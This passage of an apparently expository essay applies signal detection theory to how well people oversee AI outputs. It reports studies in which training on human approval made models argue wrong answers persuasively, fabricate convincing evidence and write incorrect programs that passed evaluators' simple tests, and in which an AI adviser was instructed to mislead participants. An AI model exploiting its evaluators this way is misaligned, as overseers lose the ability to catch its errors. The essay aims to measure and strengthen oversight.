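| | After | 30% | 26% | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Programs | Before | 70% | 33% | 0.98 | −0.05 |
| | After | 52% | 44% | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Evaluators lost most of their sensitivity to errors in programs but did not reverse their judgments. They also became more lenient with the general reward, which would have lowered H from 53% to about 36% even with d′ unchanged.

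The task-specific reward did produce a reversal, with evaluators wrong 58.5% of the time, about as large as the one for White StyleGAN2 faces. The reversal does not depend much on the assumption behind F, because F would exceed H if more than about 22% of the answers were correct, and a model guessing between two options would get half of them right. But the evaluation used 250 questions, so 58.5% is between two and three standard errors above 50%. Wen and colleagues also measured H only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

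Before training, the model often contradicted itself or offered nonsensical evidence when it argued for a wrong answer. Training made its arguments consistent and its fabricated evidence more persuasive. AI faces similarly become more convincing when their visible faults are removed. When evaluators checked the model's programs, they typically wrote a few simple tests, and after training some incorrect programs passed all of them.

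When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled evaluators far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The models were small and are now obsolete, so the effect sizes may not apply to current systems.

### Advice from a system people knew was AI

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was correct. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. In the fourth, it was GPT-5 for some participants and another person for the rest.

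The table covers conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant's first answer. H is the share of false claims that participants rejected, and F is the share of true claims they rejected.

| Adviser and questions | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, questions participants were least sure about | 18% | 24% | −0.21 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.5, first conversation, questions they were very sure about | 43% | 16% | 0.82 | 0.59 |
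| GPT-5, questions they were very sure about | 37% | 22% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Human, questions they were very sure about | 67% | 35% | 0.83 | −0.03 |

Participants were mostly lenient towards the AI, and were much more willing to accept a claim from GPT-5 than from a person. The difference in sensitivity (d′) between the two kinds of adviser could be due to chance. The only negative d′ is small and not significantly different from zero.

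The first two rows suggest that people need some knowledge of a subject to notice a false argument about it. Participants could tell true claims from false ones when they started with a firm opinion, even though half of those opinions were wrong. When they had little idea of the answer, they accepted most of what GPT-4.5 argued. People often ask AI about things they do not know, so the second situation may be common.

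Participants also needed feedback to learn which advisers to distrust. In the last conversation of the third experiment, GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and confidently. Among participants who had seen the correct answers to earlier questions, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which do not differ significantly.

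Even with feedback, people had trouble judging honesty. In the first experiment, the researchers instructed one adviser to mislead participants, and it was consistently wrong. Participants noticed that it made many false statements, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

### Why authorship may not matter

The same experiments show that people can recognise an AI and still judge its claims poorly. After the fourth experiment, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 identified it as AI, but so did 53% of those who had talked to a person. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for telling AI from human partners, compared with 0.44 for telling GPT-5's correct claims from its incorrect ones.

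People can recognise AI writing and still prefer it. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. Asking both questions together may have influenced the annotators' judgments.

Conversely, an AI's correct proof is still correct when someone mistakes it for a mathematician's. Ramos makes a similar point about personal statements in applications. AI-written documents are often rated highly, but Ramos argues that evaluators should value verifiable facts about the candidate and give no credit for polish, which wealthier applicants could always buy.

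Reviewers may also be able to check whether an answer is correct by consulting a source, running a test or asking a specialist, whereas participants in the experiments on faces had only the picture. In Wen's question-answering task, groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers, so the passages contained the necessary information. Evaluators with three minutes failed to find or use it.

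Specialists' abilities are clearer in mathematics. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI checker had reported in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 and rejected three, in which the checker had mistaken the omission of an unnecessary case for an error. The review could not show how many errors the checker missed, because it covered only those the checker had reported.

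*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used reports by two or three mathematicians on each of 16 AI proofs of research problems. The mathematicians had found a total of 24 errors in 13 of the proofs. A reviewer who approved every proof would have been right about only three.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that mathematicians' intuitions about which human papers to trust will not help them judge large numbers of papers from one AI system. It proposes formal verification, in which a computer program checks every step of a proof. Readers then need not judge how convincing the argument sounds, though someone must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

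Checks provide this protection only if they are thorough. The programmers in Wen's study could write tests but wrote only a few simple ones, and training had rewarded the model for programs that passed tests of that kind.

### A comparison with lie detection

Research on lying offers a longer record of people judging what to believe. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which people judged statements without special aids, and found an average accuracy of 54%. People recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies, which gives a low sensitivity (d′ of about 0.20) and a bias towards belief (c of 0.18). Their judgments were still slightly better than chance.

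Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the lens model to study why people are poor at detecting lies. They concluded that the main problem was weak cues, because liars and honest people behave much alike, and that people's intuitive use of those cues was fairly sound. Asking questions that are harder for liars to answer, which increases the differences in behaviour, should therefore help more than teaching people which cues to trust. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people reach about 70% accuracy with evidence-based methods, including such interviewing strategies.

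Most of the oversight results resemble those for lie detection more than the clearest reversals with faces. d′ was usually positive but small, and reviewers often leaned towards approval. If weak cues are the main reason, teaching reviewers to distrust a confident tone will achieve little, and procedures that expose errors would help them more. In an example from *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), AI models presented a wrong formula with complete confidence, endorsed it again when asked to verify it, and recognised the error only when given explicit counterexamples.

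Training a model on human approval can change which cues accompany its errors. Lie detection has no close equivalent, because few liars practise on thousands of judges and learn from every verdict. Wen's task-specific result suggests that this training can turn weak detection into detection that is worse than chance, at least when reviewers have little time.

### Testing overseers

The European Data Protection Supervisor, in guidance by EDPS (2025), describes human oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. For a reviewer who approves or rejects a system's answers, signal detection theory gives a minimum condition. If a fraction q of the answers are wrong, then

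share wrong among approved answers = q(1 − H) / [q(1 − H) + (1 − q)(1 − F)]

This is smaller than q only if H exceeds F, that is, if d′ is positive. Suppose that 10% of a system's answers are wrong. If reviewers had the same rates as Wen's programmers before training, 4.7% of the answers they approved would be wrong. With the rates that Jones's participants showed towards GPT-5, 8.2% would still be wrong, and reviewers would also reject 22% of the correct answers. With the reversed rates from Wen's question-answering task, 13% would be wrong, so using the answers without review would be safer.

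An organisation can find out which case applies only by giving its reviewers outputs with known answers, both wrong and correct. A test that contained only errors would reward reviewers for rejecting everything. In lie-detection research, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on truths, accuracy on lies, and the general tendency to believe. An oversight test also needs new cases whenever the developer retrains the system, because Wen's evaluators did worse after training changed the errors they had to catch.

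The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for some systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but potentially ineffective, and empirical tests, which take far more resources. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has the authority to stop a system, but not that the reviewer rejects wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

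Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for a test with known answers. In Wen's study, evaluators more often approved a model's wrong answers to questions with complete confidence after the model had been trained on human approval. Miller's participants were likewise often surest about the faces they misjudged. But confidence is not always misleading. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), a study of photographs, found that accuracy rose from about 30% near the bottom of a seven-point confidence scale to 82% at the top. An organisation can use a test with known answers to find out which pattern holds for a given task before it lets confident verdicts through without a second review.

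### When origin is the question

Authorship does matter for some decisions. A customer who claims a refund with an AI-generated picture of a broken product is submitting false evidence, however realistic the damage looks. Tan and colleagues studied such evidence using 200 real photographs of things such as damaged goods, cars and receipts, and 1,200 AI versions from six generators. The 136 participants, who were not selected for forensic training, caught 65% of the AI images and wrongly rejected 36% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.76.

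People correctly identified only 48.5% and 51.0% of the AI images from the two generators that fooled them most. Tan and colleagues call these hit rates indistinguishable from chance, but people labeled only 36% of real photographs as AI, so balanced accuracy was about 56% to 58%, which is poor but above chance. False alarms may do as much damage in a dispute as misses. Participants rejected 51% of the real receipts, so an honest customer would often have faced suspicion.

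Four AI models judged the same images and never called a real photograph synthetic, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the images from the generator that was hardest to detect. If these rates hold elsewhere, such a model's verdict is strong evidence when it calls an image synthetic but very weak evidence when it calls one real.

Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers and AI screening with *provenance records*, such as the industry group C2PA's Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed, and later tampering invalidates the signature. A court or insurer can check the record instead of judging the image by eye. A missing record proves little, because many older devices don't create one and some websites remove it. Even a valid record doesn't prove that the claim made with an image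 is true, since a genuine photograph of a broken vase may show somebody else's vase.
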